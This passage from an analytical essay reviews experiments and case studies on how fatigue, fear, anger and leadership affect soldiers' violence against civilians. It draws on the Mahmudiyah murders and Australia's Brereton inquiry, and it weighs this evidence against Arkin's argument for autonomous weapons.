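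*Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 2,276 participants. Sixteen of the studies linked sleep loss to worse decisions, and six found no significant effect. In one study, people who lost an hour of sleep a night did as well as people who were fully rested, but several nights of heavier loss sometimes did more harm than one night with no sleep. The review counted studies without pooling their results, so it shows the usual direction of the effect but not its size. Most of the studies used gambling games and similar tests of risk and reward, which are very different from identifying a target.

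Artillery simulations offer more direct evidence. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams worked continuously in a mock fire direction centre, where soldiers turn requests for fire into instructions for the guns. Planning and awareness of the situation were among the abilities that suffered most in the first day or two. The US Army sleep researcher Gregory Belenky later described how this could affect protected targets. When asked to shell a hospital, a fresh team checked its map, saw what the target was and refused. Later in the simulation, the team had stopped updating its map and fired without hesitation.

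The teams had stopped updating their map, a routine chore, so they did not know what they were shooting at. In a real war, they would have killed people by mistake, without anyone having become cruel. This is good evidence for the part of Arkin's case that concerns error, since software does not get tired of updating a map, though it would still shell the hospital if nobody had entered it on the map.

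### How tired cadets reason about right and wrong

In *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers* (2010), the Norwegian researchers Olsen, Pallesen and Eid had 71 officer cadets judge five moral dilemmas, once when rested and once after five nights of about two and a half hours' sleep each.

The researchers used the Defining Issues Test, which scores people's reasons rather than their verdicts. Participants read a dilemma, such as whether a poor man may steal food for his starving family, then rate the importance of twelve considerations and rank the four that matter most. Some considerations appeal to principles of justice, some to laws and social order, and some to personal interests. In the usual scoring, the first choice earns four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one, for a total of 50 points over five dilemmas. The P-score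 is the percentage of those points given to considerations that appeal to principles of justice.

The tired cadets gave less weight to principles and more to rules. Those who scored highest when rested declined most and also became somewhat more self-interested, while the low scorers hardly changed. Part of this difference may be a statistical artefact, because any group picked for its high scores includes some people who happened to do unusually well that day and will tend to score lower next time, whether or not they sleep. The artefact cannot explain why the cadets as a whole declined.

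Night work seems to have a similar effect. In *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* (2024), Sunde, Harris and colleagues gave a newer version of the test to 30 young adults, once at 3:30 a.m. on the second of three night shifts and once during the day. The average P-score was lower at night (45.9) than by day (51.3). The score for rules and social order was higher at night (26.8, compared with 23.0 by day), and the score for personal interest did not change reliably.

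The difference in P-score, 5.4 percentage points, is small. Ranking a rule first instead of a principle in just one of the five dilemmas would lower a participant's score by 8 points. Scores also varied far more between individuals, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. Sunde and colleagues always gave the daytime test last, so familiarity with the dilemmas could account for some of the difference. The earlier study, of Norwegian cadets, used both test orders, so it is stronger on this point.

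A shift from principles to rules would not obviously make soldiers more dangerous, even though reasoning from rules counts as less mature in the theory behind the test. The rules of war forbid shooting prisoners, and a tired soldier who falls back on them may behave well. He becomes dangerous if the rule he falls back on is to obey orders and he is given an unlawful one. Arkin's design for an ethical machine works by applying international law and the rules of engagement, so its supporters can hardly count reliance on rules as a failing in tired soldiers.

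In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment*, Killgore and colleagues (2007) asked 26 healthy adults at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research to judge whether various actions were appropriate, first when rested and then after 53 hours without sleep. When sleep-deprived, they took longer to judge emotionally charged dilemmas but not to answer other questions. Some also changed how readily they accepted solutions that violated their own moral beliefs. People who scored high on a test of emotional intelligence changed less.

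The main finding in the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Sleep deprivation affects moral judgment* was that sleep-deprived people deliberated more slowly. Killgore warned against reading this as a decline in "morality" or in the quality of people's moral beliefs. Sunde and colleagues mention another experiment that found no such effect after a single night without sleep. Slower deliberation could also keep a soldier from stopping a crime or from committing one.

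### Failing to see the problem coming

People can only reason about a moral problem if they notice it. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*, tested whether sleep loss makes people worse at anticipating such problems. Sixty-two first-year cadets at the Norwegian naval academy did two simulated combat missions a week apart, one rested and one after five days on about two and a half hours' sleep. Half did the sleep-deprived mission first. After a briefing and 20 minutes of planning, each cadet had ten minutes to write down every moral and tactical problem that might arise. A typical moral problem was how to limit civilian casualties from artillery, and a typical tactical one was how to reach the target area unseen.

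Three raters, who did not know which cadets were tired, sorted the answers and rated how likely each problem was and how serious it would be. The weighted score is the sum of these ratings.

| Average per cadet | Rested | Short of sleep | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral problems foreseen | 2.96 | 2.02 | −32% |
| Tactical problems foreseen | 4.70 | 3.51 | −25% |
| Weighted score, moral problems | 12.50 | 8.02 | −36% |
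| Weighted score, tactical problems | 17.79 | 11.66 | −34% |

These are medium to large effects by the usual standards of psychology, and they are more worrying than the shift in moral reasoning. A commander who does not foresee that his gunners will be unable to tell fighters from villagers will not plan for it. *Battlefield ethics training* cites other research linking sleep loss to a weaker ability to recognise moral issues.

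The tired cadets listed fewer moral and tactical problems, and the two declines were similar, so fatigue does not appear to impair moral foresight in particular. The average importance of the problems they listed did not fall significantly, and Olsen and colleagues suggested that training had made identifying the most obvious ones almost automatic. Tired people may also write less in ten minutes, leaving out problems they would notice on the bridge of a ship. The researchers did not measure how the cadets then conducted the mission.

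The cadets slept two and a half hours a night, less than half the 5.6 hours that American soldiers in Iraq reported in 2007. They were about as short of sleep as troops in the middle of an intense operation. Soldiers in an ordinary week of a long tour would probably show weaker effects.

### Ordered to fire

Larsen (2001), in *Decision Making by Military Students Under Severe Stress*, observed what exhausted Norwegian cadets did when their superiors ordered them to fire on targets during a training raid. The cadets expected dummies, but the targets were living people. Many of the cadets fired anyway.

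The exercise cannot show that exhaustion made those who fired capable of killing, or measure how much fatigue contributed, because no rested group received the same order. Some may not have noticed that the targets were alive, which would make this another case of error. Others may have noticed but assumed that the instructors had made the exercise safe. Others may have obeyed because it was an order, as fully rested people also do in experiments on obedience.

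The best evidence that tired people knowingly do wrong is about cheating, a much smaller offence than an atrocity. Of the 25 studies that Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues reviewed, only one dealt with ethical decisions, and it found that people who were short of sleep cheated more. Cheating is at least deliberate, but it brings a reward at little risk, and few soldiers who abuse a prisoner have anything comparable to gain.

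### Fear and the cost of waiting

Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) studied fear in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* by using a cannon that fired small plastic bullets at police officers. Thirty-six officers watched a screen on which suspects suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered without one. Each officer took the test with the cannon on and with it off. When it was on, they shot more often at surrendering suspects, and their aim was worse. Fear did not seem to change where they looked. The researchers concluded that frightened officers acted more on what they expected to see than on what was in front of them, which closely resembles the "scenario fulfilment" that Arkin describes.

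Fear could cause such errors by making it harder to tell an armed person from an unarmed one. It could also make officers shoot on less evidence. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues found the second effect, a general bias towards shooting. Some bias of this kind is a sensible response to danger, as the scoring of another shooting experiment illustrates.

Ma, Correll and colleagues (2013), in *When Fatigue Turns Deadly*, had students play a simple video game in which they decided whether to shoot men who held either a gun or a harmless object. Students gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. If *p* is the probability that the man is armed, the expected scores are

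shoot: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20

do not shoot: −40*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 45*p*

Shooting gives the better score whenever *p*, the chance that the man is armed, is above one third. A perfectly calm player who wanted to win should therefore shoot a man with a 40% chance of having a gun, even though he is probably unarmed. If there were no 40-point penalty for failing to shoot an armed man, as if he could do no harm, the threshold would rise to five sevenths, or about 71%.

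The strength of Arkin's argument about self-preservation is that an army can set a much higher threshold for shooting for a robot it does not mind losing. But this gain comes from the absence of danger, and a machine's lack of emotion adds to it only if frightened people shoot even sooner than the danger warrants. The gain also shrinks if the robot is guarding a convoy with soldiers in it. Failing to shoot an armed man would again get soldiers killed, so the commander would have a reason to set the threshold lower.

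Ma and colleagues designed their game to study fatigue and racial bias. They tired half of their 77 students with 300 rounds of a task in which people name the colour of a word's letters while ignoring the word, and gave the others 30 rounds. All the students then saw 25 Black and 25 white men, each once with a gun and once without, and had 850 milliseconds each time to decide whether to shoot. Overall, they were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black and to spare an unarmed man if he was white. This bias was larger among the mentally tired students, but the difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.05).

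Tiredness did not make the students shoot the wrong people. The researchers found no racial bias in errors in either group, probably because the time limit was generous enough for nearly everyone to answer correctly. In a second study, police recruits who had slept less the night before showed more bias, but the researchers had not controlled how long they slept, so something else might explain the difference. Other laboratories have often failed to reproduce the effects of this kind of brief mental exhaustion. These studies suggest how fatigue might combine with prejudice in very fast decisions, but they provide little evidence of how often that would kill anyone.

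It is hard to put trained soldiers under stress in an experiment. *Performing when it matters* reports a randomised trial in which military participants went through simulated combat in either high heat or a normal temperature. The heat affected their heart rates but not their levels of cortisol or alpha-amylase, two markers of the body's stress response, and most measures of their thinking and decisions did not change. A null result like this may mean that soldiers cope well with stress, or only that the laboratory was not very stressful. Simulations can cause pain, for example with plastic bullets, but participants know that they will go home afterwards.

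### Anger at the wrong person

Anger is the kind of stress most obviously connected with atrocities, but it can also cause honest mistakes. In *Emotion Guided Threat Detection*, Baumann and DeSteno (2010) made some participants angry and then showed them pictures of guns and harmless objects for a fraction of a second. Angry participants were more likely than those in a neutral mood to mistake a harmless object for a gun, but no more likely to mistake a gun for a harmless object. An angry soldier at a checkpoint might similarly mistake a telephone for a weapon and shoot somebody he would never have knowingly harmed.

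Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Rage and Reason*, studied something closer to revenge. They showed people a film of a bully beating up a defenceless teenager and asked them to judge other people who had caused harm in unrelated cases. Viewers who learned that the bully had gone unpunished judged these strangers more harshly. Viewers who learned that he had been tried and punished were just as angry about the beating, but their anger did not make them harsher towards the strangers.

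In Iraq, whoever planted a roadside bomb had usually left by the time it exploded, and the soldiers who survived were angry and surrounded by people who had nothing to do with the attack. If the laboratory result carries over to war, the soldiers' anger at the bomber would spread to these bystanders, which could not happen with a machine that felt no anger.

The same experiment shows that anger alone does not lead to harsh treatment, since two equally angry groups responded differently. It measured only opinions about how much blame somebody deserved. Most people are harsher in their opinions than in their actions, and the Army's surveys found the same gap between soldiers' attitudes to civilians and their admitted conduct.

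### From a wrong button to a massacre

Acute stress has modest effects on decisions in the laboratory. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) pooled 32 datasets from 1,829 people, some of whom had gone through a stressful procedure before making decisions. The stressed participants did worse by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and by 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was unwise. An effect of 0.17 means that a randomly chosen stressed person would make worse decisions than a randomly chosen unstressed person about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if stress had no effect. Combat is far more stressful than these experiments, so its effect could be far larger. It could also be smaller, since armies select and train people for combat.

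One experiment with moral dilemmas does not suggest that strain makes people more willing to hurt others. Weippert, Rickler and colleagues (2018), in *It's Harder to Push, When I Have to Push Hard*, asked 32 men to judge dilemmas while pedalling an exercise bicycle at moderate or high intensity. In such dilemmas, a person can usually save several people by sacrificing one. The men pedalling hard tended to be less willing to make the sacrifice, at least when it did not require them to harm the victim personally.

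Such results are weak evidence for either side of the debate over autonomous weapons, because people's answers to dilemmas are a poor guide to what they do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave students what appeared to be a real choice between letting five mice receive an electric shock and pressing a button to shock a single mouse instead. The students' answers to the usual written dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button. A P-score, which also comes from answers to written dilemmas, is therefore unlikely to predict how a lieutenant will treat a prisoner.

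No ethical experiment can directly test whether these states cause atrocities, because researchers may not enrage a platoon and then leave it alone with civilians. Experiments can come much closer to testing mistaken killing, because the same error occurs in the laboratory and in the field. An officer who shoots a surrendering figure on a screen has misjudged a threat in under a second, and a frightened soldier in a doorway can do the same. It is therefore likely that fear, fatigue and anger all cause some mistaken killings, though the experiments cannot measure how many.

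A lower threshold for detecting guns explains little about a massacre, because the killers have time to see whom they are shooting. At Haditha the killing moved from a car to one house and then another. Anger could still be the motive, and the film experiment suggests how angry men might turn on the wrong people. But the anger would have to last from room to room, and in more than one man. Very severe fatigue might even make a massacre harder to carry out, since Haslam's sleepless platoon was incapable of any organised action within two days.

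## Can violations fall while the stress stays the same?

A brigade commander has little control over how dangerous his district is, but he can decide what leaders tell his soldiers about the people who live there. If violations fall after he changes that, while his soldiers are under as much strain as before, at least some violations depend on something other than strain. The best-documented attempt to make such a change took place in the same brigade in Iraq whose 28 admissions of mistreatment Warner and colleagues analysed.

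### Ninety minutes with film clips

After the Army's 2007 survey showed no improvement in soldiers' conduct, Major General Rick Lynch, whose division operated south of Baghdad, ordered a course in battlefield ethics for everyone under his command. *Engaged Leadership* (Warner, 2011) reports that senior leaders taught their immediate subordinates, who taught theirs, until the course reached the squads and teams that fought together. Soldiers therefore heard it from their direct superior rather than from a chaplain or a lawyer.

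Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the leader had a script and clips from war films. The group watched a scene from *Platoon* in which soldiers search a village after a battle, then discussed how to cope with stress and how to recognise warning signs such as cursing, pointless destruction and the killing of animals. After a scene from *Black Hawk Down*, the group discussed how to tell whether a child is a fighter.

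Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from the brigade who answered the Army's survey in August 2007, before the course, with 421 who answered about three months after the course.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member brutalise or mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
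| Would report a unit member for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the fall in hitting and kicking (p = 0.093), the item closest to an atrocity. Twenty-four soldiers admitted to it before the course and 14 after. With numbers that small, the true change could be anything from zero to a fall of more than five percentage points.

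Property damage fell by 63%. On the generous assumptions used earlier for the Army's 2007 survey, solving every soldier's mental health problems would have prevented about 14% of such damage. If the course caused even half of the fall, it prevented a larger share than that, and it took only about an hour of each soldier's time.

The share of soldiers who had faced ethical situations they did not know how to handle also fell, from 30.0% to 11.2%. Some of the earlier misconduct may therefore have come from uncertainty about what leaders expected rather than from malice or rage.

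### Was the strain really the same?

At first sight, the soldiers surveyed after the course had been through more than those surveyed before it. More had seen dead Americans (37%, compared with 29%) and dead bodies or human remains (40%, compared with 33%), and more had fired their weapons. Fewer had faced a threat without being able to respond (23%, compared with 30%). About as many had been attacked or ambushed, and about as many had searched homes, which is when soldiers have the best opportunity to damage property.

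However, the combat questions asked what had happened during the deployment. The earlier sample had been in Iraq for three or four months and the later one for about eleven, yet the shares who had been attacked or ambushed were almost the same, at 50% and 51%. If both groups counted from the start of the tour, hardly any soldiers were first attacked or ambushed in the extra seven months, so the months just before the second survey were probably calmer. Violence across Iraq did fall steeply between the summer of 2007 and early 2008.

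The distress figures are better evidence that strain persisted, because the PTSD checklist asked about the past month. The share of soldiers who screened positive for PTSD or depression was 18% before the course and 22% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So these kinds of distress did not fall, although danger may have. The surveys did not measure anger.

Combat also became less common between 2006 and 2007, but soldiers' conduct did not improve then. This makes it harder, though not impossible, to attribute the whole of the later improvement to less fighting in the district.

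Every brigade in the division took the course, so Warner and colleagues had no control group. They argued that time alone should have made conduct worse, since violations in the 2007 survey rose with time in Iraq. But that rise ended at around the ninth month, and the brigade answered the second questionnaire at around the eleventh, when violations may already have been falling regardless of the course. On a 15-month tour the rise might last longer, in which case their argument would hold. The brigade's conduct before the course was close to the average for the Army in Iraq, so this was not an unusually bad unit returning to normal.

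The soldiers may also have learned which answers were expected. Their sergeants had recently told them that decent soldiers do not smash furniture and do report those who hit civilians. The questionnaires were anonymous, and Warner and colleagues thought that this pressure was unlikely to explain the results after a gap of three months. Fewer soldiers also said they had seen mistreatment, which supports their view a little because witnesses have less to hide than offenders. But a soldier who has just learned that he must report abuse may not want to admit that he watched some and kept quiet. The course could also have increased reports of mistreatment, by teaching soldiers that a kick they once thought justified was unnecessary.

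Before the course, 34 soldiers had witnessed mistreatment and 20 had stopped a comrade from mistreating someone. Afterwards, 12 had witnessed mistreatment and 12 had stopped a comrade. The published totals do not show whether these were the same 12 people. If they were, everyone who saw mistreatment had intervened at least once, as one would expect if the course had changed what squads tolerated.

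Warner and colleagues attributed the result to the discussions with leaders rather than the films. That is plausible, but every soldier received the same package, which also included advice on managing stress and a list of protective factors that mentioned sleep and rest. A randomised trial could have tested this by giving some companies the films alone, some the discussion and some neither. The result is still promising evidence that lesser violations can fall substantially without a fall in PTSD or depression.

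### Three platoons in one company

On 12 March 2006, soldiers from 1st Platoon of B Company, in a battalion of the US 101st Airborne Division, raped a 14-year-old girl, Abeer al-Janabi, at her home near Mahmudiyah, south of Baghdad. They murdered her, her parents and her six-year-old sister, and set fire to the bodies. Courts later convicted four men.

The journalist Jim Frederick spent three years investigating the platoon for his book *Black Hearts* (2010). Soldiers told him he would not understand it unless he also looked at the company's 2nd and 3rd Platoons, which, he writes in the foreword, "had labored under exactly the same conditions". Those platoons came home with fewer losses and more of their sense of brotherhood intact.

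All three platoons were under severe strain. According to *Black Hearts: A Study in Leadership*, a review of the book, the battalion found or was hit by about 900 roadside bombs in a year and came under fire almost every day. Of the company's 135 soldiers, 51 were killed, wounded or transferred before the tour ended. Cushman (2011), in *Chain of Command Performance of Duty*, describes roadside checkpoints in insurgent-controlled territory with four men each, too few for a proper guard rota. The platoons also shared a battalion commander who, by Frederick's account, shouted at subordinates and humiliated them in front of their men.

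Leadership within 1st Platoon was worse. Kirkus Reviews notes that three of its leaders died within two weeks, and that senior officers kept comparing the platoon unfavourably with the other two. Cushman records that the platoon had three platoon sergeants in a few months, the last of whom was strict but did not lead from the front or win the men's respect. Frederick reports that some sergeants urged younger soldiers to beat suspected insurgents and mocked privates who did not hit hard enough.

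But 1st Platoon was also under more strain than the others. According to the review, nine of the battalion's 21 dead came from it. Frederick gives seven, three of whom died in June 2006, after the murders. The difference in losses before the murders was therefore smaller than the year's totals suggest. In December 2005 one of the platoon's squads worked for 56 hours without a break and then had to escort the company commander for ten more. In March the platoon began a 21-day stint at the checkpoints, two weeks longer than usual. So the conditions were not "exactly the same", and several of the differences are connected, since the deaths of leaders both caused grief and left the platoon badly led.

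Cushman, a retired general who had commanded the same brigade in Vietnam, blamed a failure of command supervision. He thought the battalion and brigade commanders should have seen by mid-December that the company was stretched too thin and changed its mission. The leadership failure he describes is therefore a failure to reduce the strain. He relied heavily on Frederick's account, which the brigade commander, Colonel Todd Ebel, disputes as one-sided. Ebel told Cushman that intelligence had shown the checkpoints to be very effective against insurgent traffic.

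Fatigue and hatred were present on the day. Steven Green, who shot the family, had been awake for 18 hours when he told the others that he wanted to kill some Iraqis in a car and say they had driven through the checkpoint. But the men discussed the crime on and off for hours, played cards and drank whisky. Paul Cortez, who was in charge of the post, had objected to Green's plan because he did not want to get into trouble. When another soldier, James Barker, proposed the rape instead, Cortez was interested, then wavered and refused. After he changed his mind, he handed out tasks as he would for a patrol, and the men covered their faces. These details suggest that stress might have eroded the men's regard for Iraqis over months, but they don't fit well with fear or anger having overwhelmed the men at the time. The men also had no senior leader nearby to stop them.

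One of the leaders whom reviewers had faulted objected in *#65 Black Hearts Review* (2010) that such accounts come close to excusing the killers, who were responsible for the crime. Individual differences could matter. The Army discharged Green for a personality disorder two months after the murders, before it knew of them. Justin Watt, another private in the platoon, reported the crime after hearing about it.

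A single case like this can show that harsh conditions were not enough to cause the crime, because most of the platoon and everyone in the other two went through them without committing such a crime. It cannot show that bad leadership made the difference, because the killers would have come from one of the three platoons even if it were only a matter of chance. Frederick compared the platoons because he already knew which one the killers came from, and it is easy to find faults in any unit after the event.

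### Killings outside the heat of battle

Australia's special forces in Afghanistan provide a case with many more incidents. In November 2020 the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force published the results of a four-year inquiry led by Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general. The inquiry found credible information that special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents, and it implicated 25 current or former members of the forces. "Credible information" is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal trial would require.

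Brereton concluded that none of these killings was a debatable decision made under the pressure of battle. The victims were prisoners, farmers and other people who were plainly not fighting, or no longer fighting, when soldiers shot them. Some patrol commanders had ordered junior soldiers to make their first kill by shooting a prisoner, a practice known as "blooding". Soldiers then put weapons or radios beside bodies to make the dead look like fighters. Acute fear explains little of this, because ordering a junior soldier to shoot a prisoner as an initiation is not a response to immediate danger.

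Accumulated strain is a more plausible contributor. The inquiry criticised Australia for repeatedly sending the same small pool of special forces to Afghanistan, and it recommended limiting how often people deploy. Years of raids could blunt a man's reactions to killing without making him feel frightened or angry at the time. But many special forces soldiers deployed repeatedly, and the inquiry implicated only a small fraction of them. In the 2007 survey, American soldiers who had done several tours were no more likely than others to report misconduct, although the survey covered much less serious offences.

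The inquiry put more weight on culture, blaming a "warrior culture" in parts of the Special Air Service Regiment that prized killing and treated the best fighters as beyond question. It found that patrol commanders, typically sergeants or corporals, had conceived and concealed the crimes, and that more senior officers had not known. Junior soldiers depended on these commanders for their place in the regiment. Because the inquiry did not compare these patrols with similar deployments under different commanders, its account of culture is a judgement based on testimony, not a measured effect. Blooding is still direct evidence of a group practice, because an experienced man had to teach it.

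### Whose opinion counts

Two years earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked Australian soldiers what influences them. Its study, *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), also covered the Philippine army and armed groups in Colombia, the Sahel and South Sudan. Its 2004 study had stressed formal law and training, while the 2018 study gave more weight to informal norms such as mateship and a warrior's honour.

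The survey of more than 400 Australian soldiers included an experiment, described on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. The soldiers read about an insurgent bomb-maker staying in a residential area of a medium-sized town and had to say whether they would recommend an attack. It would make the region much safer but was expected to kill civilians despite all precautions.

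Most soldiers who read only this supported the attack. Support was lower among those who also read that the unit's legal officer thought the attack would violate the law of war. Average opinion was close to neutral among those who read instead that most of the unit thought it unethical. Soldiers who read both were on balance opposed. Officers responded more strongly than enlisted soldiers to both kinds of information.

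No group was more tired or frightened than another, so stress cannot explain the differences between them. The experiment clearly shows that the opinions of lawyers and comrades affect what soldiers say they would recommend. It is much weaker evidence about atrocities, because an attack on a bomb-maker that also kills civilians is not deliberate violence against them and may be lawful if the expected deaths are not excessive. The soldiers also answered the questionnaire in safety, so the result does not show whether a legal officer's advice would influence them as much after three nights without sleep.

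The Red Cross researchers also found that young soldiers were influenced most by the example of junior non-commissioned officers, especially those with combat experience. Armies can use this influence to teach restraint, as Lynch's division tried to do, but in the patrols that Brereton described, men of about the same rank with plenty of combat experience used it to teach murder.

Norms can also favour the mission over civilians in less extreme ways. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* (Thompson, Granek and Vartanian, 2026) describes an experiment in which people imagined commanding a camp while civilians outside fled from shelling. About half of the civilian participants chose to keep them out, compared with about 80% of the military participants, who mostly cited the wider mission and its long-term interests. Both groups were equally safe, so the gap must come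 from differences in training, role or the kind of person who joins an army.

For *Regular Soldiers, Irregular War* (2020), the political scientist Devorah Manekin interviewed and surveyed former Israeli soldiers who had served during the second Palestinian uprising, between 2000 and 2005. She separated violence that commanders authorised from opportunistic violence that they did not, such as looting or gratuitous abuse. She calls a third kind entrepreneurial violence, which soldiers invent to help the mission when their leaders are vague about what they want. Manekin argues that differences in soldiers' behaviour depend mainly on how well the army controls its small units.

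Her argument helps explain why troops in the same army and conflict could behave so differently. But good control reduces only the violence that commanders do not want, and a well-controlled unit also carries out harsh orders more reliably. The evidence comes from veterans' memories, and the army did not assign good and bad leaders to units at random. A weak commander may lose control partly because his men are exhausted.

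Andrew Bell, who also worked on the Red Cross study, compared whole armed forces in *Military Culture and Restraint toward Civilians in War* (2016), an article on Uganda's civil wars. He attributes the relative restraint of Yoweri Museveni's rebels in the 1980s to a military culture that their leaders deliberately built through political education, a code of conduct and punishment. Guerrillas living in the bush still faced hunger, fear and loss, so hardship does not have to lead to abuse. But the rebels also depended on villagers for food and information, which gave them another reason to behave well. Culture may have mattered less than this self-interest, or it may have been how their leaders got fighters to act on it.

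### Practising restraint under strain

If soldiers must behave well when tired and frightened, it seems sensible to train them in that state. The proposal *Battlefield ethics training* (2014), by two Canadian defence researchers, recommends building ethical problems into the hardest field exercises. Its example is Maple Guardian, a three-week exercise for Canadian troops about to leave for Afghanistan. During a patrol, soldiers might come across a woman being beaten, or hear that the Afghan forces they were mentoring had stolen something or sexually abused someone. The organisers checked whether soldiers responded properly and whether each level of command passed on the report. If not, they could run the incident again, add another, or stop and talk to the leaders.

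The reasoning is that stress makes people rely on automatic responses, so an army should make the right response automatic. The proposal also suggests that breathing and mental rehearsal might help soldiers think about ethics under pressure, but presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. It does not compare soldiers who had done the exercise with those who had not. It also warns that greater moral awareness could leave some soldiers more vulnerable to distress, at least at first.

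The Australian Army's officer college at Duntroon has introduced intensive ethics training because its staff, according to The Cove, had noticed that standards slipped during long field exercises. That observation supports the view that strain affects conduct, but the college responded by training its cadets rather than making the exercises easier.

Twelve years after the Canadian proposal, Thompson and colleagues still described the effect of scenario-based training on ethical decisions as under-researched, with the course in Lynch's division a notable exception. Their team had meanwhile run two experiments on a course for unarmed United Nations military observers, in which role players acted as a militia abusing civilians. Trainees did not know beforehand which scenario the researchers were studying.

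In one experiment, the researchers varied how close the victims were. When the victims were closer, trainees said they felt more committed to saving lives, but they did not confront the militia more. In the other experiment, the militia leader was either angry or neutral. When the leader was angry, trainees tried harder to calm the situation, complied more and reported more empathy, but observers more often rated their behaviour as condescending, insulting or threatening.

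The experiment with the angry leader varied the pressure on people who had all taken the same course. Pressure increased both restraint and hostility in the same trainees, so it does not simply make people worse. But the hostility was towards an armed man who was abusing others, and the trainees were unarmed. Neither experiment compared trained people with untrained ones, so neither shows that training changed how people behaved.

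Other researchers have tried to improve how people cope with stress. *Effects of Resilience Training on Resilient Functioning in Chronic Stress Situations* compared 73 Swiss officer cadets who received resilience training with 88 who did not. The researchers assigned whole officer schools to each group, so differences between schools could affect the result. The study concerns how cadets function under stress, and showing that those who function better also treat civilians better would require further evidence. Thompson and colleagues are now testing immersive virtual scenarios, which cost less than large field exercises, but they say it is still uncertain whether such training protects anyone, how long any protection lasts and whether it transfers to real operations.

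### How a better climate could work

Good leaders might reduce violations in ways unrelated to stress, such as making it clear to a calm soldier that he may not steal. They might reduce the stress itself, by rotating men out of a checkpoint before they are worn out. Or they might change what stressed soldiers do, so that an angry soldier swears instead of hitting a civilian. Warner favours this last explanation in *Engaged Leadership*, where he argues that clear standards give soldiers a learned response to fall back on in a crisis.

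These possibilities have different implications for Arkin's argument. For example, in a variation on the invented force of 1,000 soldiers, 200 are again very angry, but the share who hit a civilian also depends on their leaders.

| | Share of 800 calmer soldiers | Share of 200 angry soldiers | Total who hit a civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders tolerate abuse | 4% | 12% | 56 |
| Leaders punish abuse | 2% | 3% | 22 |

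Better leadership prevents 34 assaults although nobody is any less angry. But anger still contributes to assaults under both kinds of leader. Under the tolerant leaders, it accounts for 16 of the 56 assaults, since only 40 soldiers would have hit someone if the angry men had behaved like the rest. Under the strict leaders, it accounts for 2 of the 22. So anger had helped to cause 14 of the 34 assaults that better leadership prevented.

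In this example, anger strongly affects misconduct where leaders tolerate abuse but has very little effect where they punish it. To test this in real units, researchers would need to measure anger and misconduct in the same soldiers before and after a change in leadership and see whether the link weakened. Warner and colleagues published the link between combat exposure and mistreatment only for the survey after the course. Combat exposure still predicted mistreatment then, so the course had not removed whatever in combat leads to abuse.

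If the pattern in the example is right, removing anger would do more good in armies whose leaders tolerate abuse than in armies that already punish it. In both, the same leaders would also decide where to send autonomous weapons and what to let them attack.

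## How much violence against civilians comes from orders, policy and group practice?

Senior American and Australian commanders had officially forbidden the crimes described so far. In other wars, leaders have wanted civilians dead. Political scientists study this kind of killing by comparing whole wars, and the death tolls are often far too high for individual soldiers' anger to explain.

### Killing civilians as a strategy

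Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004), in *Draining the Sea*, looked for mass killings in 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. They defined a mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. Mass killings were significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars, and much more likely when the guerrillas had strong local support or posed a major military threat.

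The title comes from Mao Zedong's comparison of guerrillas to fish and the population to the sea. Guerrillas are hard to find, but they rely for supplies on villagers, who can neither hide nor defend themselves. Valentino argues, in a passage quoted in Political Violence at Glance's *Political Violence Thought of the Week* (2012), that some governments therefore find it easier to attack the villagers.

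The scale of the killing makes rage an unlikely main cause of its link with guerrilla war, although such wars frustrate soldiers more than most and rage could contribute. The threshold of 50,000 deaths is about 2,000 times the toll at Haditha, and armies can hardly kill that many people without planning, supplies and their leaders' consent. The study is less informative about differences between kinds of war. *Civilized Barbarism*, on colonial violence, notes that the study pools colonial wars with civil and interstate ones and does not consider what drives the killing of civilians in colonial wars in particular.

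Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two main reasons for targeting civilians. In long wars of attrition, governments grow desperate to win and to reduce their own losses. In wars of conquest, they want to get rid of people who might resist or later rebel. His example of desperation is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which was meant to starve the country and which sailors could enforce without being angry with anyone.

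Democracy and international law offer civilians limited protection. Downes (2007) found in *Restraint or Propellant* that democracies fighting wars of attrition kill about as many civilians as autocracies do, and perhaps more. Valentino, Huth and Croco studied interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that signatories of the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than non-signatories.

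Desperation is a form of stress, but here it affects a government rather than frightened soldiers. This gives supporters of autonomous weapons an argument missing from Arkin's list. If machines took most of the losses, a government might feel less pressure to shorten the war by starving or bombing civilians. But it would still want to win, and a war between replaceable machines might drag on. A government that wanted land without its inhabitants would have the same motive to attack them as before.

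### What stronger armies do

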